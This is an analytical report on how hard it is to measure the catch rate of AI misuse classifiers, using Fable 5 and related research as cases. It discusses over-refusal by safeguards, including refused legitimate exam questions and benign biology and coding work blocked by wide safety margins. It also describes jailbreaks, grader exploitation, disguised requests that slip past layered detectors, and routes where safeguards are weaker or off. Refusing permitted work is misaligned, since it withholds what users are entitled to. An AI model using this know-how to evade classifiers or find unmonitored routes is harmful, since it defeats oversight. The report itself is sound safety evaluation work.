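The mix of questions alone can change a catch rate substantially. Sharma and colleagues gave their red-teamers ten questions. For the hardest question, four reports contained an answer with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and for the easiest, more than 30 did. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of requests on some topics and 80% on others. If nine tenths of a test set's prompts come from the first group, the measured catch rate is 97.1%. If half of real attackers' requests come from the second group, the same classifier's catch rate in use is 89.5%.

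In cybersecurity, testers can't always tell from a request whether it belongs in the harmful set at all. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, which the classifiers should always block;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or breaking into a client's network to test it, which they should also block for now;
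- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, of which they block a large fraction;
- benign use, such as debugging and analysing logs, which they should allow.

A hired tester and a criminal may send identical requests in the second group, differing only in whether they are authorised. Someone who writes prompts for an evaluation can declare the intent behind each one, but the developer usually has to guess it in live traffic. These classifiers also don't cover some harmful requests, such as fraud that involves no malware, so even perfect recall on all four groups would leave those requests uncounted.

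Most of the test sets stay fixed even though attackers adapt. In the same system card as the 407 flagged episodes, Anthropic reports that red-teamers at the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single offensive cyber questions within a few hours, but could not yet reliably extract complete long tasks. The two results are compatible because nobody in the 407 episodes was trying to get past the classifiers.

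Adaptation can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is, because an attack success rate can include answers that would not have helped an attacker. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful participants had mainly exploited the automatic grader. Some rephrased a question until it was nearly harmless, and others scored points by eliciting very long answers. The researchers judged many of the high-scoring answers much less useful than an unguarded model's.

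The deployed classifier may also differ from the one tested. Anthropic's production classifiers in 2025, for example, were smaller than the tested ones. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones were consistently more robust, which suggests that the smaller production classifiers gave less protection. However, the prototype they red-teamed refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for it to be deployed unchanged. Size is not the only factor, though. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built takes almost no compute to run, and it nearly matched a classifier made from a complete language model on their test set, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

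Measuring recall in live traffic would avoid most of these problems, but it requires a way to find the misuse that the classifier missed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes its real-time classifiers as "assessed via bug bounties and other red teaming", which again means testing by people who attack the system on purpose.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

Developers present their safeguards as layers, but multiplying the layers' miss rates together gives the system's miss rate only if the misses are independent. Whatever gets a request past one classifier may well get it past another. Suppose two classifiers each catch 90 of the same 100 harmful requests. If their misses are independent, the second catches nine of the ten that the first misses, and the system catches 99%. If the second misses eight of those ten, the system catches only 92%. The second classifier's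 own recall is still 90%, because it misses just two of the other 90 requests.

In general,

system recall = 1 − *mk*,

where *m* is the share of harmful requests that the first layer misses and *k* is the share of those misses that the second layer misses too. Separate tests of the layers don't reveal *k*. Two published rates of 90% are consistent with any system recall from 90% to 100%.

Sharma and colleagues added the layers one at a time, so their experiment allows a rough estimate of *k*. With the input classifier alone, 2% of attacks succeeded. Adding the output classifier reduced this to 0.5%, so about a quarter of the attacks that got past the first classifier also got past the second. The estimate applies to attackers who knew how the system was built but were still learning to beat it. A method designed to defeat both classifiers at once would push *k* towards 1.

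Cunningham and colleagues examined the overlap more directly by comparing the scores that different classifiers gave each of their red-team exchanges. Two text classifiers of different sizes, trained on the same kind of data, ranked the attacks more similarly than the probe and the larger text classifier did. A weighted average of the probe's and the larger text classifier's scores also let fewer attacks through than a weighted average of the two text classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to test it, which inflates the result a little, but equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair. So a developer can make *k* smaller by choosing layers that work in different ways. However, agreement across all attacks is only an indirect guide to *k*, because *k* concerns the few attacks that the first layer misses.

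In a cascade, a first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better second stage, which then decides. A request is caught only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can't catch what the first misses. Two stages with 90% recall each would together catch 81% of harmful requests if their misses were independent, and at most 90% if they weren't.

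The first stage therefore has to be very sensitive, and it can be, because its false alarms only use extra computing time. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. OpenAI also uses two stages for biology. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first is a fast classifier that determines only whether the content is related to biology, and the second makes the judgement that takes more computing. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. Harmful content that the first stage misses lowers the recall of either system, but a catch rate for the second stage alone would not count it.

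### From one request to fifty

A person following the main pathway to a weapon that Anthropic considers needs dozens of answers, so the safeguards have to stop a whole campaign. If a classifier caught 95% of harmful requests and its misses were independent, the chance of getting 50 through in a row would be 0.05⁵⁰, or about one in 10⁶⁵. An attacker who kept trying until 50 got through would need about 1,000 requests, and an account with 950 blocked requests would be hard to overlook.

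A universal jailbreak removes this protection without changing the catch rate. Suppose 20 people each send 50 harmful requests. Nineteen have no working method, and the classifier blocks all their requests. The twentieth has a universal jailbreak and gets all 50 answers undetected. The classifier has caught 950 of 1,000 requests, or 95%, but one person has everything needed for the next step.

Campaign-level recall, the share of attackers whom the safeguards stop before they have enough answers to be dangerous, is the measure that matters here. In this example it is also 95%, but the two figures match only because everyone sends 50 requests. If the nineteen unsuccessful attackers each give up after five blocked requests, the classifier has caught 95 of 145, and request-level recall drops to 66%. If they instead use a script to send thousands of requests that all get blocked, request-level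 recall rises above 99%. Campaign-level recall stays at 95% in both cases, because the twentieth attacker still gets the same 50 answers.

Sharma and colleagues assume that steps are independent in a simple model of a multi-step scientific process. Their most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they give an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. If every step needed a detailed answer, the attacker would complete a ten-step process with a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, and a twenty-step process with a probability of 0.004%. The researchers call the model illustrative and list independence among its simplifications. The assumption may be nearly right for that red-teamer, because they had no universal jailbreak. An attacker who has one can expect an answer to step 20 about as confidently as to step 1,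 so requiring many steps no longer provides protection.

Red-teaming can measure campaigns directly if testers require one method to work on a set of questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability only if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found one such attack in about 198,000 attempts on their final system. This result is more relevant to the safeguard claim than a catch rate, though it also depends on how many of the attempts were serious.

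### The fallback rate and the safety margin

When Fable 5's new classifiers fire in Anthropic's apps, the system sends the request to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and notifies the user. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason code unless they have set up a fallback. In real use, fallbacks occur in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to early Anthropic data cited by the website Tech Jack Solutions, which notes that nobody has verified the figure independently.

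The fallback rate is a field metric that divides all alarms, right or wrong, by all sessions. It isn't recall, which divides the number of harmful sessions caught by the total number of harmful sessions. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are harmful, and the classifiers raise 40,000 false alarms. The fallback rate is 4.01% if they catch all 100 harmful sessions and 4.00% if they catch none.

The fallback rate also differs from a false positive rate in Anthropic's sense, which covers only blocks that the classifier isn't supposed to make. When a security professional's request for an exploit triggers a fallback, the classifier has worked as intended, even though the user has done nothing wrong. The fallback rate counts such cases together with real errors and the rare catches of actual misuse. It approximates a false positive rate per session only if every session by a well-meaning user is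 counted as harmless.

A rate measured per session also depends on how many requests each session contains. Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that a chat session may contain little more than one request, while an autonomous coding run can make hundreds of calls to the model over several hours. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering the classifiers, a fallback would occur in 0.5% of five-request chats and 26% of 300-request runs.

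Researchers can also confuse units. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the original classifiers' 0.38%, a drop of almost nine tenths. But the 0.05% is a share of queries, while the 0.38% is the increase in refusals among 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations. When they compared systems on production traffic, the previous generation refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

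An average also hides large differences between topics. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes independent tests that counted refusals as wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56%. If the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, it refused about two in five of these legitimate exam questions. A biologist could therefore encounter fallbacks much more often than a novelist using the same product, even if its overall fallback rate is under 5%.

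Anthropic chose to accept many of these false alarms. A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system blocks the exchange. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets this threshold low enough to block some requests it believes are benign. The company calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin gives some protection against weak jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that makes requests look only slightly safer may unblock some inside the margin while the dangerous ones stay blocked.

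Widening a given classifier's margin, by lowering its threshold for blocking, catches more misuse but causes more false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million requests include 100 harmful ones. At a high threshold, the classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, or about 500. At a lower threshold, it catches 97 and wrongly blocks 2%, or about 20,000. The lower threshold adds nearly 2,800 false alarms for each additional catch. That may be justified if the seven requests could contribute to a biological weapon, but it is hard to defend if they ask for something a search engine would reveal. A fallback rate measures the disruption this choice causes but not the misuse it catches.

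A better classifier can both stop more attacks and raise fewer false alarms. The red-teamed prototype built by Sharma and colleagues refused 44% of traffic. When they applied an improved training method to the prototype's rules, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. Fewer of the old attacks succeeded as well, although nobody had yet attacked the new version. Retraining can also increase false alarms. In an experiment from May 2025, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of earlier attacks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. In June 2026 the company repaired Fable 5's cyber classifier after a reported jailbreak and again accepted more false alarms, in this case on routine coding and debugging.

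Since then Anthropic has been narrowing the margin in some areas. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announces a retrained classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. For cybersecurity, Anthropic kept a wider margin on the next version, Fable 5.1. Its safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

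The biology announcement gives a figure for false alarms but not for the catch rate, saying only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. An 85% fall in fallbacks could come from the classifier distinguishing better between harmless and dangerous biology, from a more lenient threshold, or from both. Anthropic says it rewrote the rules in detail and retrained the classifier, which favours the first explanation. An outsider could check this by comparing the catch rates of the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including some from people who had tried to beat the new one.

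## Can missed misuse be counted when no victim reports it?

To compute recall in live traffic, a developer needs to know how many harmful requests its safeguards caught and how many they missed. Reviewers can confirm the catches by reading them. The misses are mixed in with millions of harmless requests, and nobody reports them. Banks have a similar problem with card fraud, but most customers eventually notice and report charges they didn't make.

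### How banks learn what they missed

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a fraud detection system based on one that the researchers' industrial partner runs. Automatic checks refuse some payments immediately, for instance after a wrong PIN. A classifier scores the payments that went through, and investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards to ask whether the payments were theirs. The paper assumes that investigators can check 100 cards a day. Its two datasets of European online purchases average about 160,000 and 185,000 payments a day, of which roughly 0.2%, or more than 300, were fraudulent.

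Cardholders supply most of the other labels. Someone who finds an unfamiliar charge on a statement disputes it, and the bank that issued the card may then reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. According to *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), chargebacks are one of the most common fraud labels in online commerce. They arrive late because people take time to notice the charge and file a dispute. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured this delay, known as verification latency, on a working system. The system's operators had blocked 1% of the compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud on the card, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Some cardholders reported frauds weeks afterwards.

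The system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe counts a payment as genuine if no one disputes it within a fixed period, such as a month. This mislabels any fraud that the cardholder overlooked, but it gives every authorised payment a label. The bank can then calculate what share of a given day's known fraud its classifier had flagged.

Counting fraud before late reports arrive gives a misleading answer. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) examines reporting delays for payments made in April and May 2026 using the labels available in October, which still leave out frauds that people will report later. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a detector that kept flagging users after the date of the last confirmed fraud. The study attributes the gap to unfinished labelling, which would make correct flags look like false alarms and the detector's precision look worse than it was.

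Waiting doesn't remove the bias from investigating only flagged cases. The newest labels all come from payments the classifier flagged, so a classifier retrained on them learns little about fraud that looks ordinary. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried a standard correction, which gives more weight to the checked payments that most resemble typical traffic, and found that it didn't work on these labels. Insurers have the same problem, since they observe fraud only in the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) points out that an insurer choosing which claims to investigate has to trade off catching familiar kinds of fraud against learning about new ones. When a bank blocks a payment, it never observes the outcome. *SR-Fraud* (2026) infers the outcome from a proxy, and warns that this does not reveal the true label of any individual blocked payment.

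The standard remedy is to check some cases at random, including ones that look fine. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, builds a decision procedure on such audits and proves a limit on what they can show. The payments a bank approved today, whose labels haven't arrived, could all be genuine or all be fraudulent, and everything the bank has observed so far could be the same in either case. Any guarantee about current risk therefore needs an assumption about how fast fraud can change. In Deng's procedure, the bank states this assumption in advance, as an allowance that grows with the average age of the audits. For example, if audits averaging three months old put the error rate at no more than 0.5%, and the bank allows for a rise of 0.1 percentage points a month, it can claim only that the current rate is at most 0.8%.

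### What is different about conversations

Card fraud that a bank misses can still be counted if the card's owner sees the charge on a statement and reports it. In the weapons pathway, the person who sends the harmful request wants the answer and has no reason to report it, and any future victims don't know that the conversation took place, so even waiting ten years for reports wouldn't help. If a developer treated every unreported conversation as harmless, the only harmful requests on record would be the ones its safeguards had caught, and its measured recall would be 100% however many they had missed.

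Most harmful requests never lead to harm, because the person gives up or fails. When harm does occur, it may be impossible to trace it to a model. A company attacked with ransomware can see the damage but can't tell whether a chatbot helped write the code.

Intent is also hard to establish. An investigator can ask a cardholder whether they made a payment and usually get a truthful answer, but asking a user whether they meant to build a weapon is much less useful. Reviewers have only the text to judge from, so the developer first has to define "harmful" in a way that they can apply. For example, reviewers can judge whether a request is for a procedure that the policy prohibits, but not whether it comes from a dangerous person. Even with a good definition, the resulting ground truth is a judgement about the conversation rather than a record of what happened afterwards.

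Some evidence of misuse comes from outside the safeguards. Police may find conversations on a suspect's devices. Victims of fraud, extortion or harassment can report it, sometimes with messages that investigators can match to a model's output. Leaked logs from a criminal group could include requests that no classifier flagged. A developer can check its records to see whether its safeguards caught each case at the time.

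These cases are few and unrepresentative. If police identified ten offenders and the safeguards had flagged eight of them, the estimated recall would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%. True recall could well be lower than the estimate, because offenders whom police catch are probably less careful than the rest, and careless offenders are also easier for a classifier to detect. There may be no such cases for biological weapons.

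When some victims report misuse, statisticians can try to estimate how many don't. *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets* (2022) does this for Snapchat, using a model that infers the size of a hidden population from repeated counts of its visible part. In simulations, its estimates centred on the true numbers, though they varied more when the chance of detection was only 1%. But if the count is always zero, there may be no offenders or there may be offenders whom nobody detects, so developers have to look for missed cases of the most severe kinds of misuse themselves.

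### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct method is to have people read a random sample of the requests that the safeguards let through. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests. The safeguards block 400 that reviewers confirm as harmful. Reviewers also read 10,000 requests chosen at random from those the safeguards let through, and find none harmful.

A clean sample of 10,000 passed requests is almost no evidence of high recall. If a share *q* of passed requests is harmful, the chance that a random sample of *n* is all clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who were reporting no complications in a series of operations. Here the upper limit is 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 misses among nearly 10 million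 passed requests. Recall could therefore be as low as 400 out of 3,400, or about 12%.

A larger clean sample raises the floor slowly at first:

| Passed requests reviewed, none harmful | Misses that remain plausible | Lowest plausible recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 57% |
| 1,000,000 | 30 | 93% |
| 1,425,000 | 21 | 95% |

To show 95% recall, reviewers would have to read about 1.4 million passed requests without finding a harmful one. At a minute each, that is almost 24,000 hours, or about twelve people working full time for a year. Even if the safeguard's true recall were 97%, reviewers would probably find a harmful request. The safeguard would have missed about 12 among the 10 million requests, and the chance that none of them appeared in the sample would be only about one in six. Finding one wouldn't show that recall was below 95%, but the developer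 would then need an even larger sample to show that it was above.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful request. If they notice only 80%, the 10,000 clean reviews count as only 8,000, the highest plausible number of misses rises to 3,750, and the lowest plausible recall falls below 10%. Disguised requests are the most likely to get past both a classifier and a tired reviewer.

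Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show why recall is so much more expensive to estimate than most other measures. If people label a random sample of all traffic, the number of labels they need is approximately

*n* = *r*(1 − *r*) / (*w*²*b*),

where *r* is recall, *w* the standard error they will accept and *b* the base rate. To estimate a recall of 80% with a standard error of five percentage points, they need about 64 harmful requests. With a base rate of one in 10,000, finding 64 takes 640,000 labels. With a base rate of one in a million, it takes 64 million. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, has no *b* in its formula, which makes it cheap to estimate and nearly useless here.

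Random review is much more practical for common behaviour. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) applies detectors to a public collection of chats. The main validation checked only turns that a detector had flagged, so it gave a good estimate of precision but could not estimate recall. A person then read 29 turns that the detector had passed and found four missed cases, or 13.8%, with an interval from 5.5% to 30.6%. If 13.8% of passed turns were missed cases and the detector correctly flagged 50 of every 1,000 turns, it would miss about 131 cases among the other 950, and its recall would be about 28%. A small sample can therefore reveal poor recall when the behaviour is common, but it is too small to establish good recall when the behaviour is rare.

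### Sampling by classifier score

Reviewers can save effort by reading a larger share of the requests that look suspicious. Social media companies have a reason to learn how, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that "accuracy" here should mean precision and recall. They ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments, most of them harmless. Because there were so few toxic comments, the filter could classify nearly 95% of all comments correctly while removing only 33% of the toxic ones.

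One method for estimating recall uses a second classifier to sort the comments that the filter let through into bins by how likely each is to be toxic. People label a small random sample from every bin, then spend most of their remaining effort on the bins where the answer is least certain. Each bin's result is weighted by the bin's size. A poor second classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people decide the labels and every bin contributes. In its best configuration, the method needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

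In that test, though, 4.1% of the passed comments were toxic, more than 100 times the highest rate still plausible after the 10,000 clean reviews above. Suppose harm is rarer, and the developer sorts its 10 million passed requests into 100,000 with high scores and 9.9 million with low scores, then reviews 10,000 from each group. Reviewers find 20 harmful requests in the high-scoring sample, which implies 200 in that group, and none in the low-scoring sample.

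The best estimate is now 200 misses, for a recall of 400 out of 600, or 67%. Reviewers found real misuse that the safeguards missed, which a random review of the same size probably wouldn't have caught. But by the rule of three, the low-scoring group could contain about 2,970 more misses, so recall could be as low as about 11%. Finding one harmful case in the low-scoring sample would add 990 to the estimated misses and lower the recall estimate from 67% to 25%.

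If an attacker disguises a request well enough to look harmless to the scoring classifier, it falls in the low-scoring group, where reviewers read only about one request in a thousand. If the developer skips that group to save money, the reported 67% covers only misuse that looks suspicious to the classifier. Marchant and Rubinstein improve on fixed bins by updating the sampling after each batch of labels to focus review where it reduces uncertainty most. This helps when later finds resemble earlier ones, but no such method can direct reviewers to a type of misuse unlike anything they have labelled so far.

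### Measuring misuse in private logs

Large-scale review also means that strangers read users' conversations, most of which are harmless and some intimate. Several tools are meant to extract information from logs without exposing individuals. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes one of them, Anthropic's Clio, which uses a language model to extract attributes such as the topic from each chat, groups similar chats, and uses a model to summarise each group. Clio removes groups with few chats or users, for example fewer than 50 chats, and checks the summaries for personal information.

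Removing small groups helps protect privacy but makes rare misuse harder to find. A harmless trend with 3,000 chats would appear in the results, while a new method of getting weapons advice that people had used in 30 chats might disappear. *CLIOPATRA* adds to the pressure to hide such details by showing that someone who inserts their own chats into the data can extract information about another user's chats.

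*Urania* (2025) offers a formal guarantee, called differential privacy, that adding or removing one conversation can only slightly change the probabilities of the possible outputs. The tool adds random noise as it groups and counts conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) later applied it to requests for Google's Nano Banana image model. In that study, a model answers multiple-choice questions about each conversation, and the researchers see only noisy totals.

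A developer could use the same method to check whether the user in each conversation is seeking help with a weapon. For one total over millions of conversations, the noise could be as small as a few conversations either way. The model's mistakes would be a much bigger problem. Suppose 500 of 10 million conversations are harmful and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would produce about 10,000 false positives, and the total would barely change if the real number of harmful conversations were 1,000. Somebody would have to read the flagged conversations to find the real cases, which is what the tool is meant to avoid.

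*Urania* protects the privacy of individual conversations, and *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that protecting a whole user would require limiting how much each user contributes. That limit would hide the difference between a person with 50 suspicious conversations and a person with two. For the weapons pathway, which takes dozens of answers, this is the most important difference.

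Consent and product rules narrow the data further. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which estimates how often ChatGPT models misbehave rather than how often users do, uses de-identified chats from people who allow their data to improve the models. It excludes temporary chats, enterprise customers, developers' API traffic and the coding product Codex. A careful attacker would prefer several of these channels. An estimate of how common misuse is, based on the remaining chats, would not cover those channels or any traffic the provider doesn't store.

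### Comparing two detectors

A developer that runs two separate detectors can estimate how many cases of misuse both missed from the overlap between the cases they catch. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose a real-time classifier finds 400 harmful requests and an offline monitor finds 300, all of which reviewers confirm, and 240 requests appear on both lists. The classifier caught 240 of the monitor's 300, or 80%. If the monitor's finds are typical of all harmful requests, the classifier caught 80% of those too, so there must be 500 in total. In symbols,

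*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 400 × 300 / 240 = 500,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two lists' lengths and *m* is their overlap. The monitor's own recall is 60%. Together the detectors found 460 requests, which leaves an estimated 40 that both missed.

This method requires no review of clean traffic, and its sampling error is modest. The classifier's estimated 80% has a 95% interval from about 75% to 84%. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes an equivalent calculation for two inspectors checking products. It uses the number of defects that only the first inspector found, only the second found, and both found. The corresponding counts here are 160, 60 and 240. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors find defects independently, and developers have good reason to doubt that assumption when dealing with attackers.

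Suppose attackers also sent 500 disguised requests that neither detector can recognise. The two lists would be the same, so the formula would still give 500 cases and 80% recall. But there would be 1,000 harmful requests, and the classifier would have caught 40% of them. The narrow interval doesn't account for this error, because it reflects only chance variation among requests that at least one detector could find.

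As with layered classifiers, detectors that work in different ways miss fewer of the same requests, while a detector trained on another's labels will probably miss many of the same ones. For example, a detector that examines sign-up details and account activity might find an attacker whose wording gets past every text classifier. A third detector would let analysts check whether some pairs overlap more than chance predicts, although it couldn't reveal requests that all three miss. The police cases and leaked logs mentioned earlier come from outside the company and can also serve as a second list, but there are usually too few of them.

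Gaps shared by both detectors push estimated recall up, so a low estimate is more informative than a high one. If two similar detectors give an estimate of 50%, the true figure is probably no better, which casts doubt on the safeguard claim. An estimate of 95% mainly shows that the detectors overlap on the misuse they can recognise. Detectors that specialise in different kinds of misuse can produce the opposite error. They overlap less than independent detectors would, which makes the estimated total too large and estimated recall too low.

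### Planting test requests

A developer can create requests whose correct label it already knows, instead of searching for unknown misses. Airports test their security this way. Covert inspectors carry imitation weapons through checkpoints, and software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether the screener responds. The testers know how many threats they introduced, so they can calculate what share got through.

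Testers can seed a language model's traffic with misuse requests and count how many the safeguards catch. If they send 400 and the safeguards catch 380, the estimated recall is 95%, with an interval from about 92% to 97%. This estimate doesn't depend on how common misuse is in real traffic. A few hundred test requests therefore give more precision than random review of a million real ones could, but they measure recall on the testers' requests instead of the attackers'.

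An inspector carrying an imitation weapon tests the whole airport checkpoint, including whether the scanner is on, while an inserted picture tests only the person watching the screen. Similarly, a test request sent from an ordinary customer account checks both the classifier and its connection to the product. Feeding text directly to the classifier won't show whether a product is running it. Testers can also add known harmful requests to the passed traffic that people review. The share the reviewers recognise would replace the invented 80% in the random-review calculation above.

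Realistic test requests are harder to make than the imitation guns used to test airport screening. An imitation gun can have the same shape and density as a real one, but a harmful request has no fixed form, and attackers change their wording once they learn what gets blocked. If testers copy requests that the safeguards caught before, they test only cases the system is known to handle correctly. If they write new ones, they may use more technical language than a novice would, or state the harmful purpose more openly. Successful red-team attacks and misses found by other methods are better sources, because each has already got past some version of the safeguards. But they do not represent average misuse, so the developer should report their catch rate separately from that of blunt requests.

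The test accounts have to be realistic too. A real attacker may have months of innocent history or a stolen login, while a tester's account may be new, be paid for with a company card and send only test requests. Account monitoring could flag the tester's account for those reasons without recognising the request as misuse. If testers use staff accounts that are exempt from some checks, they may record failures that wouldn't occur with an ordinary attacker's account.

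Testers also can't learn from isolated requests whether the safeguards stop a long campaign. They would need to run accounts for weeks and attempt the whole series of questions. If they ran 20 campaigns of 50 requests each and the safeguards stopped 19 in time, they would have sent up to 1,000 requests but have only 20 independent results. The interval for campaign-level recall would run from about 75% to nearly 100%.

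If the safeguards fail during a test at this level, the model may produce the harmful procedure in full, and the company then has to keep that answer secure. Testers can reduce this risk by asking for harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones. However, a classifier trained to distinguish the two may be right to let such a request through, so a miss no longer clearly counts as a failure. This problem is smallest when the test only has to confirm that a classifier is running, because testers can then use any request it reliably blocks.

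### A nuclear classifier in live traffic

Anthropic has described a case that includes both a test on prepared prompts and an accidental seeded test. It worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. After spending a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment, the agency's staff gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency couldn't share its classified knowledge and Anthropic couldn't share its users' chats, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts.

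The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. In live traffic, where conversations about nuclear weapons of any kind are rare, a classifier that never flagged anything would label far more than 96.2% of conversations correctly.

Finding no false alarms is also weaker evidence than it appears. If the set had 400 prompts, about 108 were benign, and by the rule of three the false positive rate could still plausibly be almost 3%. That rate would produce nearly 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear topics.

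Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about those events. A further step that summarises several flagged conversations together had more context and correctly identified them as harmless. The artificial prompts had not prepared the classifier for a change in what ordinary people were discussing. Live use exposed this weakness because people could examine the false alarms.

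Missed requests left no such trace. In the company's example of success, the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was active. They therefore couldn't adapt their prompts to it, which is one of the main strengths of a seeded test. The example also shows that the classifier was working on at least some live traffic.

But Anthropic does not report how many such prompts the red-teamers sent or how many the classifier caught. A classifier that caught half of them would have produced the same anecdote. The company concludes that live use "confirmed that the classifier works effectively beyond our testing environment", but it gives no recall figure for that use. It could have calculated recall for this kind of prompt by comparing the red-teamers' records with the classifier's flags, counting only prompts in the share of traffic that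 the classifier was monitoring.

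## Does every route to the model carry the same safeguards?

Anthropic ran its nuclear classifier on a share of Claude traffic, so any recall figure from that trial would have described only that share. Recall figures for other safeguards are limited in the same way, because people reach a large model through many routes, such as an app, a programming interface (API), a cloud company that resells the model, or a contractor's job, and a safeguard that works on one route may be missing from another. Coverage is the share of routes, or of traffic, on which a safeguard is running. It is much easier to measure than recall because nobody has to judge which requests were harmful.

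### The routes and who guards them

Anthropic has published enough for a partial inventory of the routes to its models. The largest gap is access through other companies' clouds. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to document how its models would meet the safety standard in a partner's cloud, where the safeguards might differ. In its public safeguards report that year, Anthropic said it had documented this internally but would not share it, for confidentiality reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the report who runs the classifiers in a partner's cloud, who keeps the logs or who investigates an alarm.

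| Route | Real-time weapons classifiers | Stored conversations | Vetting of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's app and API | On for models under the stronger protections | Yes, within retention and privacy rules | Checks for fraudulent sign-ups |
| Coding tools | Should match the API if they connect through it | Depends on the customer's agreement | As for the API |
| Cloud resellers | Anthropic sends test prompts to Amazon's and Google's clouds | Evidence confidential in 2025 | Evidence confidential in 2025 |
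| Customers exempted from classifiers | Off or reduced | Anthropic monitors their use | Manual, by Anthropic |
| Customers with zero data retention | Can run | None | As for the API |
| Fine-tuning | Anthropic reviews its assumptions before offering this access | No details in the 2025 report | No details in the 2025 report |
| Contractors who rate answers | Off for biology until April 2026 | Transcripts, but no record of alarms | By outside vendors |
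| Employees | An internal setting can switch them off | Mostly, though some use went unlogged | Employment |

Fine-tuning lets a customer train the model further on the customer's own examples. It can weaken the refusals the developer trained into the model, while leaving separate classifiers intact if they run on that route. In 2025, Anthropic named fine-tuning as a form of access that could make safeguards harder to enforce. Before the company offers fine-tuning or puts a model on a new kind of product, its responsible officer has to reconsider the assumptions behind the whole safety argument.

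The inventory also changes as a developer adds sellers. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, customers could get it through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, according to Peak of Trending's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls* (2026), an anonymous blog post. The consistency tests that Anthropic described in February covered only the first three, so a test list unchanged since then would miss Microsoft Foundry.

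Some attackers are also harder to find because different companies hold separate logs. TryHackMe's *Anthropic reports data harvesting activity linked to Claude* describes networks of fraudulent accounts spread across the API and third-party cloud platforms. An investigator with records from only one platform would find only part of such a network.

### What a provider can do without logs

A zero data retention agreement forbids the provider from storing a customer's requests and answers. A real-time classifier can still protect this traffic because it needs the text only while the model is answering, but offline monitoring can't because there is nothing to analyse afterwards. If the classifier raises an alarm, an investigator can't look up the account's earlier requests, and if it misses a new jailbreak, the developer has no example from that traffic for retraining.

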